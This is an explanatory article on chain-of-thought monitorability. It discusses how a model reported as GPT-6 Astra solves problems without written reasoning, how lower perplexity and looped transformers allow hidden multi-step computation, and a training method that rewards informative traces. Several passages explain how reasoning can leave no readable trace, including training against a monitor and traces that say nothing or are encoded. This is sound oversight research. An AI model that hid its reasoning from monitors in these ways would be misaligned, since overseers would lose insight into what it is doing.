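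According to AISI figures reported by 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written work that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the model itself answers much faster.

Students taking the AIME have three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. Many of the experiments on altered traces used AIME problems. If Astra can solve a typical one without a trace, most of the steps it writes when solving it would probably look decorative. Researchers would need problems well above such a model's no-CoT horizon to learn whether it searches in its text. Even then, the model could do much of its search without writing it down, so a direct solution in the trace would not show that it had considered only one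 approach.

OpenAI's November report found two things that improve no-CoT reasoning. One is lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to produce fine-tuned models that are more capable without a chain of thought. A plausible reason is that human writing often skips steps. A textbook may follow a problem directly with its answer, and to predict that answer well without having memorized it, a model must work it out before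 the next word.

A correlation can't show how much of the gain comes from prediction itself. Models with lower perplexity are usually larger and trained on more data, and either might help them compute more in one run. The cause of the gain makes little difference for monitoring, since developers will keep trying to improve prediction anyway.

Companies that handle millions of requests also have a financial reason to prefer shorter traces. According to Инк, OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation.

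### Looped models

The other factor in OpenAI's report is architecture, the way a network's parts fit together. Press reports have focused on one design. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, OpenAI disputed a report by The Information that a new technique might have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said it had not aimed for this. The looped design is therefore widely reported but unconfirmed.

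Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes the idea briefly. The model takes an intermediate result and passes it back through the transformer several times before it produces a token. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

1. The input goes through layers 1 to 16 once.
2. The activations go through layers 17 to 32, and the result returns to the start of layer 17.
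3. This happens four times in all.
4. The final result goes through layers 33 to 48, and the model writes one token.

The network stores weights for only 48 layers, but each token goes through the equivalent of 16 + 4 × 16 + 16 = 96 layers. The model outputs no text between the loops.

Unlike filler tokens, loops add sequential steps, which iterated squaring needs. If each squaring took one layer, the looped model could do about 96 squarings before it had to write out an intermediate result, instead of 48. With a fixed number of loops, it would still run out of steps well before a thousand squarings. A design that could loop for as long as the problem required would not have this limit, and could carry out a long search without producing any text.

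Researchers who have the weights can still study hidden loops by training probes on the activations from each pass or by changing those activations, as they already do with ordinary models. Outsiders can't do this with Astra. Text also has an advantage over activations, because a mathematician can grade it.

### Training for informative traces

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI also expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve, although it calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies.

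Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an attempt to push the other way. They add a stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a question q, a trace z and an answer a has the general form:

I(z; a | q) = E[ log₂ P(a | q, z) − log₂ P(a | q) ]

The last term is the chance of the answer averaged over all the traces the model might write for that question. Suppose a model counting regions for 8 points answers 99 half the time and 128 the other half. A trace in which the model counts chords and crossings might raise the chance of 99 to 98%, a gain of log₂(0.98/0.5), or about 0.97 bits. A trace containing only "Let me think carefully" leaves the chance at 50%, a gain of 0 bits.

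The method needs no correct answers and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar's team tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor because of training to shorten them, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the traces and made the traces more relevant to the final answers.

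The definition also shows where the method may not help. If a model always answers 99, the answer is certain before anyone reads the trace, so every possible trace scores zero. This happens on problems the model can reliably solve without writing out its reasoning. A trace can also be informative about an answer without explaining it. "It should be 99" predicts the answer as well as the whole argument about chords and crossings does, and so would the same words in rot13, if the model could read them.
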